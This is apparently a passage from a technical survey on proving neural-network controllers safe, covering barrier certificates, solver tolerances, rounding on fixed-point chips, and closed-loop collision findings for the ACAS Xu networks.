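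The formulas for real systems contain terms such as v², which standard network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, N³V, that encloses the curves of these terms between straight lines, passes the simplified problems to a standard verifier, and rechecks every suspected violation against the exact formula. For networks of ReLU neurons, which output either zero or their input, N³V always finds a violation if there is one.

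Teuber and colleagues tried the tool on cruise control with two networks, and each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network, with four layers of 64 neurons, chose a forbidden acceleration for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these choices led to crashes in simulation. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where the tool had found violations. The retrained network passed everywhere except in a small region where the cars are less than 0.08 length units apart. The safety proof for a trip of unlimited length therefore needs a backup controller that brakes in this region.

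The same study shows how a bounded tool can go wrong on the induction step. Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check that no run leaves the invariant within one control period. NNV cannot represent the invariant's curved edge, so they started it from a smaller set that left out the states near the edge. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the retrained network for distances between 2 and 3, and also the original network, which is known to be unsafe. A wrong command does the most harm near the edge, so a one-step check that leaves out those states does not prove safety for all time.

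dReach accepts curved sets and would not have this problem, but the time that Z3 needed for the maze suggests that it would struggle with the size of the network.

In a larger test, Teuber and colleagues examined a collision-avoidance controller for aircraft, which has a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 neurons. They took the envelope and its invariant from earlier work and checked eight of the networks for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Two passed in about 20 minutes each, the ones used after the pilot has been told not to climb or not to descend. The other six failed. For each of these, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all the regions where the network goes wrong, which numbered from about 5,000 to 49,000. In one case the network advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six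 seconds later.

The two proofs cover infinite time, but only under restricted conditions. Like the earlier work, they leave out the advisory that tells the pilot there is no conflict. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found violations for these two networks as well.

### Real numbers and fixed-point chips

All these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. A chip in a car or an aircraft rounds at almost every operation, so the network it runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that this difference can invalidate the safety guarantee.

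Their example is a robot that moves towards a wall and cannot reverse. At each control step it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 that does not take it past the wall within one period. This rule is safe for ever in real arithmetic. But at the wall the only permitted speed is exactly 0, and the smallest positive error takes the robot past the wall. Stopping earlier does not help, because a small forward error in every period eventually carries the robot across any remaining distance. The vehicle that brakes to a standstill in front of its wall has the same weakness.

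The remedy is to let the robot reverse, so that it can correct for an error it has already made. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe a game that tests an envelope for this weakness. The controller chooses a permitted command, and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount. The opponent may also alter the sensor reading. An envelope is robust if the controller can always choose a command that stays safe whatever the opponent does. The network passes if it chooses such a command in every state of the invariant. A separate program, Daisy, then generates fixed-point code for the network and guarantees that its rounding error stays within the permitted amount.

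On the rail, controller B tolerates any command error below 0.26, the same limit as for a steady wind. Truncating the command after two binary digits causes an error of at most 0.25, which is within that limit. The controller with offset 0.76 tolerates an error of only 0.0016, so it needs ten binary digits. The borderline controller tolerates no error.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert tested three networks from earlier work and a cruise control network with three settings that they trained themselves. The stricter check took longer for the three older networks but remained practical:

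| Network | Real numbers (min) | With permitted error (min) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Cruise control, three settings | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collision avoidance, after "do not climb" | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| Collision avoidance, after "do not descend" | 15.8 | 19.1 |

The first network's acceleration could be off by 1.0, which required a new envelope because the old one assumed that full braking was exact. The network with three settings (brake, hold and accelerate) could be off by only 0.01. Even a tiny error can make that network switch settings, so the check has to show that both settings are safe wherever this can happen. Daisy took between one and a half and two hours to produce the code for each network.

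This answers the objection about rounding well, and it also covers inaccurate sensors and actuators. It does not cover errors in the plant's equations, so a gust of wind that acts throughout the flow has to be in the plant model from the start. The test for robust envelopes is also one-sided. It may fail because the invariant is larger than it needs to be, and a smaller one might pass.

### When nobody has an invariant

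Most of these methods leave the hardest part, finding an invariant, to the user. Zhou and Tripakis chose their rectangle by hand and leave generating candidates automatically to future work, noting that finding invariants automatically is undecidable in general. They also mention a heuristic by Amir, Schapira and Katz that infers simple invariants for learned controllers in communication networks, where special features of the system make the check easier. VerSAILLE needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe. Such envelopes exist for well-studied problems such as cruise control and collision avoidance, and tools can now synthesise some of them. Of the methods here, only that of Lechner and colleagues learns its invariant from scratch, and it did so for systems with two or three variables.

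A failed search for an invariant does not show whether a controller is safe. Lechner and colleagues' algorithm returns "Unsafe" when its time runs out, but this means "unknown", because the algorithm cannot show that a set of weights is unsafe. They list a method for showing this as future work.

A failed one-step check returns a state in I whose successor lies outside I. A bounded search from the initial set may show whether a real run can reach that state. If it finds such a run, the successor is also reachable, so the controller is unsafe if the successor is unsafe, and otherwise I must grow to include it. If the search finds nothing, the user can remove the state from I and try again, but the state may still be reachable beyond the bound. If this process yields no invariant, the user has only the bounded verdict for the number of seconds it covers.

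## Barrier certificates and their numerically robust forms

An inductive check follows the plant for one control period, so if the plant's motion is curved, the check must enclose the solutions of its differential equation. A barrier certificate avoids this step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that its zero level separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. If the system moves back towards the safe side wherever B is zero, no trajectory from an initial state can reach an unsafe one. The differential equation gives the direction of motion at each point directly, so this condition can be checked without enclosing its solutions.

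### Three conditions and why they are enough

The method applies most simply to a closed loop x' = f(x) whose controller reacts at every instant. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, call a differentiable function B a strict barrier certificate if it meets these conditions:

- start condition: B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state
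- unsafe condition: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- boundary condition: ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 for every state with B(x) = 0

The gradient ∇B gives the slope of B in each variable, and ∇B · f is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory.

Suppose a trajectory starts in an initial state and later reaches an unsafe one. B is at most 0 at the start, positive at the unsafe state, and continuous along the trajectory, so there is a last moment before the unsafe state when B equals 0, and B is positive from then until the unsafe state. But the boundary condition makes B decrease at that moment, so B is negative just afterwards, a contradiction. The argument holds however late the trajectory reaches the unsafe state, so the system is safe for all time.

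### The carts with continuous feedback

If the controllers react at every instant, the position obeys x' = 0.8 − tanh(x) for A and x' = 0.5 − tanh(x) for B. The function B(x) = x² − 1 is a natural candidate for the rail. It is at most −0.99 on the initial interval and positive exactly where the cart is off the rail. The boundary condition concerns only the two ends, x = −1 and x = 1, where the rate of change is 2x times the speed:

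| Controller | Rate at x = −1 | Rate at x = 1 | Boundary condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3.12 | 0.077 | fails |
| B | −2.52 | −0.523 | holds |
| Borderline | −3.05 | 0 | fails |

Controller B is therefore safe for all time, and the proof took two evaluations of tanh.

A failed condition rules out only this function. For controller A no other function can work, because the front cart passes the end of the rail after about 4.9 seconds. The borderline controller has no strict certificate either, even though it is safe. Any candidate would have to go from zero or below at x = 0.1 to zero or above at x = 1, so at some point in that range it would be zero and either rising or level in x. The cart moves upward everywhere below 1 and stands still at 1, so at that point the candidate would not be falling along the cart's motion, as a strict certificate requires.

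### What sample-and-hold changes

The proof for controller B assumes that the command always matches the current position. In the sampled loop, a cart can arrive at the fence with a command from an earlier reading. If the controller reads the position only every two seconds, a cart that starts at −0.1 gets the command 0.600, keeps it, and runs off the rail after 1.83 seconds, even though the certificate is still valid for the continuous loop.

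With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the outdated command can be treated as a disturbance. On the rail, B's command never exceeds 1.262, so the cart moves at most 0.126 between readings. Since tanh has a slope of at most 1, the held command differs from the current one by at most 0.126. At x = 1 the current command is −0.262, so the held command is also negative, and at x = −1 the held command is well above zero. The boundary condition therefore holds for every possible held command, so the sampled cart is safe forever.

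This repair works for periods up to about 0.2 seconds. That limit is conservative, since the one-step check of the whole rail still succeeds at 1.5 seconds. But the repair requires only bounds on the speed and the controller's slope, which are often available even when the plant's motion over a whole period is hard to enclose.

### A neural steering controller, checked with dReal

Tuncali and colleagues used barrier certificates on a car that follows a straight line at constant speed V and steers through its turn rate u. Its state is the distance d from the line and the angle θ between its heading and the line, with d' = V sin θ and θ' = −u. A network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons computes u from d and θ. They trained the network with an evolutionary search that adjusted its weights to reduce the tracking error in simulation. The car starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, or about 11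 degrees. A state is unsafe if |d| exceeds 5 or |θ| reaches almost 90 degrees.

The procedure looks for the certificate as well as checking it:

1. The program simulates the loop from random starting states.
2. A linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, picks the coefficients of a quadratic function W that is positive and decreases along the simulated trajectories.
3. dReal searches the states that are neither initial nor unsafe for one where W does not fall at a rate of more than 10⁻⁶. If it finds one, the program simulates from that state, adds the result to the constraints and goes back to step 2.
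4. The program picks a level ℓ so that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains the initial states and misses the unsafe ones. dReal checks both properties.

If every check succeeds, B = W − ℓ is a strict barrier certificate. If the linear program has no solution or the iteration limit is reached, the result is inconclusive. The simulations only supply candidates, so their rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. Tuncali and colleagues must still assume that the deployed controller uses exactly the weights and functions in dReal's queries.

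They tested 12 network sizes and ran the procedure 30 times for each, with different initial simulations every time. The table gives the averages.

| Neurons | Candidates tried | Time per dReal query in step 3 (s) | Total time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 43 |
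| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

The time does not grow steadily with network size. The 300-neuron network took almost ten times as long as the 700-neuron network. Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to the heuristics dReal uses to split and discard boxes. The 30 runs for each size used different simulations but the same trained network, so the averages cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of that network's particular weights.

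Checking the car controller, which has a thousand neurons, took two and a half minutes. This is far faster than Z3 was on the maze controllers of Zhou and Tripakis, where a network with two layers of 64 neurons took more than an hour. However, the car problem is easier because the network has a single hidden layer and the query concerns only the sign of a rate.

Tuncali and colleagues caution that this was a first attempt and that they had not applied the technique to real-world designs, so they had not met the scaling problems such designs would bring. The proof is for a straight line, although they trained the controller on a path with corners. At a corner the angle θ jumps, and the proof covers what follows only if the new state still lies inside the ellipse. The proof also assumes continuous feedback, as the proof for the carts does.

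Step 3 requires W to decrease everywhere between the initial and the unsafe states, which is stronger than the boundary condition. The program can then use any level ℓ that separates the two sets, but the check fails for every W if the loop comes to rest outside the initial set. This happens with controller B, whose cart starts between −0.1 and 0.1 and settles at 0.549, where no W can decrease because the state stops changing. Enlarging the initial set to [−0.1, 0.6] solves the problem. W = (x − 0.25)² then decreases everywhere on the rail outside that set, and any ℓ between 0.1225 and 0.56 gives a certificate.

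### Why exact conditions fail in a δ-solver

To check a certificate with dReal, the user searches for a counterexample to each condition. For controller B and B(x) = x² − 1, a counterexample to the boundary condition is a position where x² − 1 = 0 and 2x(0.5 − tanh(x)) ≥ 0. Weakening expands the solutions of the equation from the two ends of the rail to a thin band around each end. The rate of change of B(x) in these bands is still about −0.5 or lower, so δ = 0.001 causes no false alarm.

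The fence lies exactly on the edge of the unsafe region, so, as in the one-step check of the whole rail, no δ guarantees a proof of the unsafe condition until the user moves the fence inward, for example to |x| = 0.9.

Stability proofs have a similar difficulty, but the user cannot remove it by moving anything. A system is stable at a resting point if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every other trajectory. Both V and its rate of change shrink to zero near the resting point, so close enough to it, a decreasing V is indistinguishable from a constant one within any positive tolerance.

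For controller B, V = (x − 0.549)² is a Lyapunov function. Near the resting point, V changes at a rate of about −1.5V. With δ = 0.001, every position within about 0.026 of the resting point therefore satisfies the weakened condition for a counterexample. Cutting δ by a factor of 100 reduces this distance to about 0.0026, but it stays above zero for any positive δ.

### Rules that leave room for error

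A numerically robust rule asks for slightly less at the resting point and slightly more at the fence. The weaker goal is ε-stability, which applies the definition of stability only to distances of at least ε. Inside that radius the system may do anything, such as oscillate. An ε-Lyapunov function V proves this if there are positive numbers ε′ < ε, β < α and γ such that:

- V is at least α everywhere outside the radius ε
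- V is at most β everywhere inside the smaller radius ε′
- V falls at a rate of at least γ everywhere outside the radius ε′

A trajectory that starts within ε′ never gets beyond ε, though it may leave the inner ball. To get beyond ε, it would have to go from the inner ball, where V is at most β, to the outer radius, where V is at least α > β. V would have to rise along the way, but it falls whenever the trajectory is between the two.

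For controller B, with V as above, ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, the rule holds with α = 0.01, β = 0.0025 and γ = 0.0036. Many other values also work, and this freedom makes the conditions robust. The slack here is enough for dReal's default δ of 0.001. In general, the user can estimate α, β and γ from the ranges of V and its rate, and so only has to search for ε′.

An ε-barrier function similarly requires B ≤ −ε on all initial states and, for some positive γ, a rate of change of B of at most −γ wherever B = −ε. The system then never reaches B > 0, and the band between −ε and 0 separates the level set B = −ε from the unsafe region. For controller B and B(x) = x² − 1 with ε = 0.1, this level set is at |x| = 0.949, and the rate there is −0.45 or lower. The cart with offset 0.76 settles at 0.996, so it needs a much thinner band. With ε = 0.004, the level set is at 0.998, the rate is −0.0015, and δ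 = 0.0005 is small enough to confirm it.

Both rules are sound and relatively complete. Soundness means that if a δ-complete solver confirms the conditions, they hold exactly, and the system is ε-stable or safe. Relative completeness means that if a function satisfies the conditions, the solver must confirm them for every sufficiently small δ > 0. For barriers, relative completeness also requires a reasonably simple initial set, such as one defined by strict inequalities. The completeness is relative because someone has to supply the function.

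The necessary δ can be tiny. dReal confirmed ε-Lyapunov functions with δ = 10⁻⁵⁰ for a pendulum and δ = 10⁻²⁰ for a simplified jet engine. The hardest published example is a car's powertrain with four variables: the pressure in the intake manifold, the ratio of air to fuel, and two internal variables of the controller. dReal confirmed a degree-four polynomial as an ε-barrier function for it. The example shows that the method works on a realistic plant, but its controller is conventional, with an integrator and no learned component.

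Another variant, the elastic barrier, allows trajectories to leave the set B ≤ −ε for a limited time. Every trajectory that starts in the set must be strictly deeper inside it after some time T, and must stay below B = 0 by a margin until then. This condition adds a margin to the return argument for starting sets, and it resembles n-step induction in continuous time. Checking it takes more computation because the solver has to follow the dynamics for time T.

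A weight on a spring with friction shows why one might accept that drawback. Its position p and speed v obey p' = v and v' = −p − v. For B = p² + v² − 1, the rate of change is −2v², which is zero whenever the weight stands still, so the ordinary ε-barrier rule fails at the two points of the circle B = 0 where v = 0. After one second, every trajectory that started in the disc B ≤ 0 is within distance 0.93 of the origin. The elastic rule therefore holds with T = 1, and no trajectory leaves the disc, although the rule would allow it.

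### Which safe systems have a barrier

The borderline controller is safe and has no strict certificate, so safety alone does not guarantee that a certificate exists. Safety with a margin does. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, considers systems in which a disturbance of size at most r can change the rate f(x) at every moment, as wind does on the rail. The theorem assumes that:

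- f is locally Lipschitz, which means that it has no infinitely steep slopes
- no trajectory from the initial set becomes unsafe under any disturbance up to r
- the set of states reachable under these disturbances, including its edge, does not touch the unsafe region or its edge
- this reachable set is bounded, or a single limit on the slopes of f holds everywhere

For every r′ smaller than r, there is then a barrier function whose boundary condition holds under all disturbances up to r′.

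The proof uses the difference between the two disturbance limits, r and r′. If a trajectory starts just outside the reachable set and is subject only to disturbances up to r′, the unused part, r − r′, is enough to steer some trajectory from inside the set onto the same path. The trajectory from outside is therefore in the reachable set after a short time. So the reachable set attracts nearby states, and classical theorems guarantee a Lyapunov function V that measures how far a state is from the set and decreases over time. For a small enough c, V − c is the barrier.

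Controller B with continuous feedback meets the assumptions for winds up to 0.2. Its cart then stays between −0.1 and 0.867, and the slope of tanh is at most 1. For the borderline controller, even the slightest steady wind eventually carries the cart past 1, so the theorem does not apply.

The assumption about the edge matters in the case between these two, when the wind is exactly tanh(1) − 0.5. B's cart then approaches 1 without reaching it, so it is safe, but the edge of its reachable set touches the edge of the unsafe region. Liu notes that Ratschan's related 2018 theorem does not state this assumption, although its proof seems to use it.

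The theorem guarantees that a barrier exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the construction starts from the reachable set, which usually cannot be computed. Liu leaves open whether every robustly safe set has a barrier that an algorithm could compute. The barrier also need not be quadratic or otherwise simple, so a failed search over quadratic functions, such as the one for the car, is no evidence that a controller lacks a certificate of some other shape. Liu also proves a version for discrete-time systems, where the barrier condition is essentially that of an inductive invariant.

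### Conditions that accept unsafe systems

Replacing "<" with "≤" in the boundary condition makes it unsound. Liu points out that the original 2004 paper on barrier certificates, by Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie, used the weaker condition. The function B(x) = (x² − 1)³ gives a counterexample. It is negative on the initial interval and positive off the rail. Its slope, 6x(x² − 1)², is zero at both ends of the rail, so its rate of change there is 0 under any controller. The weaker condition therefore holds even for controller A, which runs off the rail. The strict condition rejects B because it requires a negative rate of change at both ends.

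Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015), in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance*, explain the same failure for invariants defined by equations. Where the function's gradient is zero, its rate of change is zero along every possible motion, so the condition does not constrain the system. They repair the rule in two ways and prove both versions sound with Nagumo's theorem, which states that, for a closed set and a system with unique solutions, no trajectory leaves the set if and only if the direction of motion at every edge point is into the set or along its edge.

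Nagumo's theorem shows that the weaker condition, with "≤" in place of "<", is enough to prove safety if the barrier function's gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, because a rate of 0 then means motion along the boundary. The function x² − 1 has slope 2 at x = 1, so it proves the borderline controller safe under the weaker condition. A δ-solver cannot reproduce this proof because it cannot distinguish a rate of 0 from a slightly positive one.

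Another way to use "≤" soundly is to require that B never increases anywhere, not only where B = 0. Ghorbal and colleagues note that such conditions are very conservative and can fail even for simple invariant sets. They fail for controller B with the barrier function x² − 1, because x² grows as the cart moves from 0 to 0.549.

Verifiers usually check the conditions on a box. Showing that a Lyapunov function V decreases throughout the box does not prove that every trajectory starting there converges to the equilibrium. A trajectory can leave the box while V is still decreasing, and the check does not cover what happens outside.

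Suppose a controller holds a weight with position p and velocity v near 0 by setting v' = −p − v, but switches off when |p| exceeds 1, after which the weight coasts. Under this control, V = 3p² + 2pv + 2v² changes at the rate −2p² − 2v², so it decreases everywhere in the box |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 except at the resting point. A weight that starts at p = 0.9 with v = 0.9 nevertheless passes p = 1 after 0.13 seconds, at a speed of about 0.68, and never comes back.

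Li and colleagues give the additional condition that such a check needs. In discrete time, from every state in the box where V is below a chosen level, V must decrease and the next state must lie in the box. In continuous time, the system must not move outward at any point on a face of the box where V is below the chosen level.

For the weight, a user can restrict the claim to the largest level set that fits inside the box, V ≤ 5/3, which covers 59% of it. The condition from Li and colleagues allows a larger region. The set V ≤ 3 extends outside the box, but where it meets the face p = 1, the velocity v is zero or negative, so the weight does not move outward. The same holds on the other three faces. Every trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V ≤ 3 therefore stays there, and this region covers 87% of the box. The weight that left the box started in one of the excluded corners.

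In continuous time, Li and colleagues also leave out a small region around the resting point. The check then proves that every trajectory from the large region enters the small one in finite time and stays there, which is close to ε-stability.

The same mistake is possible with barrier certificates. If the user checks B(x) = x² − 1 for controller A only between −0.9 and 0.9, the boundary condition passes without testing any point, because the fence is at x = ±1, outside that range. The box has to contain the whole fence. It did in the car study, because the unsafe set included everything outside the rectangle and dReal proved that the ellipse does not intersect the unsafe set.

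### Networks as certificates

The car study used quadratic functions, whose level sets are ellipses. The set of states from which a machine can be kept safe often has corners or hollows that an ellipse fits badly. Ghorbal and colleagues extend strict barriers to sets defined by several polynomial inequalities, combining the polynomials with maxima and minima. The rail, for example, is the set where max(x − 1, −x − 1) ≤ 0. Where two terms are equal, both must decrease if they are combined by a maximum, but only one needs to if they are combined by a minimum.

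Other researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate. A ReLU network is piecewise linear and has no gradient where two pieces meet, so the usual boundary condition does not apply there. Ren, Xue and colleagues prove an exact condition for such networks in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (AAAI 2026). They write the certificate as a network h with the signs reversed, so that h ≥ 0 is the safe side. The safe side is invariant if and only if, in every linear piece that the set h = 0 properly passes through, the rate of change of h along the system's trajectories is zero or positive wherever h = 0. The result requires the set h = 0 to be exactly the boundary of the safe side.

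On the rail, h(x) = 1 − |x| is such a network, with two ReLU neurons. Its slope is −1 near the upper end and 1 near the lower end. At x = 1 the rate is 0.262 for controller B, which passes, and −0.038 for controller A, which fails. The rate is 0 for the borderline controller, and the condition correctly accepts it because a piece that the fence crosses always has a nonzero slope.

The condition is exact, so it can also refute a certificate, which Ren and colleagues say no earlier method for ReLU certificates could do. If a certificate is refuted, its proposed set is not invariant or fails to separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. The system may still be safe, and another certificate may prove it.

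Their program finds a piece of the fence by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe point, and then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it has found them all. This reaches every piece only if the fence is connected. In each piece, an optimiser looks for a point where the rate is negative. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal searches for a proof. If dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", the question stays open, but this did not prevent a verdict in any of the 24 tests:

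| System | Variables | Proved | Refuted | Shortest time (s) | Longest time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.9 | 774 |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 | 19,686 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7.8 | 22,571 |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 348 | 31,113 |

An earlier exact method from 2023 settled only five of these cases, all in the two-variable system. It has to examine every combination of pieces that meet at a point, or 1,023 for ten pieces. The new method was faster in all but one of the cases that both methods completed.

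The number of variables affects the running time much more than the number of neurons. A certificate with 192 neurons took 13 minutes for the two-variable system, while one with 24 neurons took 8.6 hours for the six-variable system. Only the certificates are networks in these tests, and the systems are differential equations without a learned controller. If the controller were also a network, every query in every piece would be harder.

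*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) gives an exact safety test for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, without a trained certificate. The safe set has flat faces and may have flat-sided obstacles cut out of it. Within one linear piece of the controller, the speed at which the system moves outward across a face is a linear function of the state, so its maximum lies at a corner of the area where the piece meets the face. Testing finitely many corners therefore decides whether the system can ever leave the set, and the program can skip pieces that do not touch the set's boundary.

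The test determines only whether the given set is invariant. For the vehicle in front of the wall, the set of all positions short of the wall would fail under any controller. Jouret and colleagues consider the completeness of their test an advantage over trained certificates. When training yields no valid certificate, the user cannot know whether none exists or training failed to find one.

### Bound propagation instead of an SMT solver

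Checking a barrier means showing that some expression is positive throughout a region, which verifiers built for neural networks can also do. Li and colleagues describe how their verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions, then combines these into a lower bound for the whole expression on a box. If the bound is positive, the expression is positive throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half, since linear functions fit better on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. For continuous-time barriers, the verifier bounds the certificate's gradient the same way.

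With the safe side again at h ≥ 0, Li and colleagues require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh, for some positive number α, throughout the safe set and not only on its edge. A trajectory that starts at h₀ > 0 therefore has h of at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, so h never reaches zero. The condition also rules out the trick with the cube, because (1 − x²)³ violates it for controller A near x = 1 whatever α is.

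For controller B, with h = 1 − x² and α = 0.2, the verifier has to show that 0.2(1 − x²) − 2x(0.5 − tanh(x)) is positive on the whole rail. The minimum is about 0.057, near x = 0.3. Plain interval bounds, which are cruder than linear ones, can prove this after cutting the rail into ten pieces, with the smallest pieces between x = 0.125 and x = 0.375.

α,β-CROWN usually cuts a multidimensional box in two along the dimension that affects the bound most, whereas the method of Zhou and Tripakis cuts along every dimension at once. The total number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

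According to Li and colleagues, their verifier can in principle handle many of the problems that dReal handles, and scales much better. Its answers are also easier to interpret when a check fails, because it reports "falsified" only if it has found an actual state that breaks the condition. It searches for such a state with gradient-based optimisation before attempting a proof, and a training procedure can add the state to its data and try again. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a violation before time runs out, it returns "unknown".

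## How bounded results have been reported as general safety

A verifier ends its run with a word such as "safe" or "verified". In one of Li and colleagues' example programs for their verifier, the last line prints only this status, and the range of states it applies to, from −2 to 2 in each variable, appears only in the code above. Anyone who copies the word into a summary without the range claims more than the program proved. For controller A at k = 46, the verdict is correct, but the summary "the controller is safe" is false because the cart runs off the rail 0.03 seconds after the checked time ends.

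### Four premises between a verdict and a safe machine

A safe verdict has the form "no run of this model that starts in this set reaches an unsafe state within this bound". To conclude that a machine is safe in use, one needs four more premises:

- closed loop: the proved property concerns the plant and the controller together, not the network alone
- initial set: every state in which the machine really starts belongs to the checked set
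- horizon: the machine never runs for longer than the checked time, or a separate argument covers the rest
- model: whatever the real machine can do, the model can do too

Each of these premises can fail on its own, as the cart examples show. If controller A runs indefinitely, only the horizon premise fails. If it runs for four seconds but the cart starts at 0.5, the horizon is long enough but that position is outside the initial set. Controller B is safe forever in still air but runs off the rail in a steady wind of 0.3, which the model leaves out.

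An unsafe verdict needs fewer premises than a safe one. If a tool finds an actual run of the exact model that ends in an accident, and the machine can start where that run starts and behaves as the model does, then the machine can have the same accident, and searching further would not change that.

### Proofs about the network alone: the ACAS Xu collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first computed the advice as a very large table. A later proposal replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Which network is used depends on the previous advisory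 and on how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude.

These networks became one of the most popular benchmarks in neural network verification. Most of this work verified open-loop properties. One such property requires a network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier can prove that the network does this for every such input. But whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on how quickly the drone turns and on what the networks command in the following seconds.

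Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions. They chose assumptions that favour the system. Sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the networks' operating range. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision.

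Their method works backwards from the accident:

1. It divides the unsafe states into small cells by position, heading and speed.
2. For each cell and each possible last command, it computes exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states, after rounding each state to a grid, and keeps the states for which a network really gives that command.
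4. It repeats the last two steps until no earlier states remain, or until one of them is a permitted start.

If no earlier states remain for any cell, the loop is safe. If the search reaches a permitted initial state, it has found a complete run to a near collision. The rounding turns the networks into a kind of lookup table, so the method can run them without analyzing their layers. However, a proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way. Bak and Tran point out that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe.

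With a coarse grid, the unsafe states fill 1,267,200 cells. The search took less than a minute to find runs that end in a near collision. Bak and Tran then started from the same points with the original networks, without rounding, and these runs also ended in near collisions.

In one run, the drone is slow and the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the turn is too late. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving away from its path. The system commands a turn back into that path, causing a near collision that would not have happened otherwise. In a further run, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input is the cause.

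The proofs about the separate networks may all have been correct, but they left out the closed loop. Bak and Tran's results show how much the other premises matter too. At fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder, their method proved the rounded loop safe in about a minute. An earlier study took 227 hours of processor time to prove a similar but simpler system safe at the same speeds. But the system is not safe across the whole range of speeds its designers intended, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder.

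Bak and Tran then looked for a range of speeds in which a proof succeeds. They proved the rounded loop safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (more than 1,090 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises), which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a near collision with the original networks. The proof for the faster drones covers encounters of any length, because the backward search had no preset horizon and ran until no earlier states remained, but it checks for collisions only once a second.

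A forward check with a fixed horizon could easily have missed the 159-second run. The networks give one advisory a second, so the run lasts about 159 control periods, while the longest proofs at this year's verification competition cover 50.

The title also uses "unsafe" in a technical sense, meaning that at least one run from a permitted start ends in a near collision. Such runs were rare when Bak and Tran simulated encounters with random starting conditions in batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million. The starting conditions were spread evenly over the whole operating range, so these rates are not estimates for real traffic.

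The original evaluation of the system instead measured how much it reduces the risk of a collision compared with flying without it. A system can do well by that measure and still cause some collisions, as in the chase from behind. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range would let the system command a turn earlier, though the networks would probably need retraining, and that an additional "do not turn" advisory might also help. Their title limits the finding to the neural network version of an early prototype.

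### Starting sets and horizons: a car on a hill and six goal regions

Verisig, which turns a network into a hybrid system, came with two demonstrations. In the first, an underpowered car must gather speed by backing up the hill on its left before it can climb the hill on its right. The car starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. It earns a reward of 100 for reaching the top and loses up to 0.1 per step for using its engine. Reinforcement learning researchers consider the task solved if a controller averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that the reward is at least 90 from every starting position.

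The starting range was divided into 13 pieces. For 12 of them, there is a proof that the car always reaches the top within 112 steps. The proof failed for starts between −0.6 and −0.59. Starting from exactly −0.6, the car earned a reward of 88. It must have reached the top, since otherwise its reward would not have been positive, but it lost 12 points on the way and so needed about 120 steps or more.

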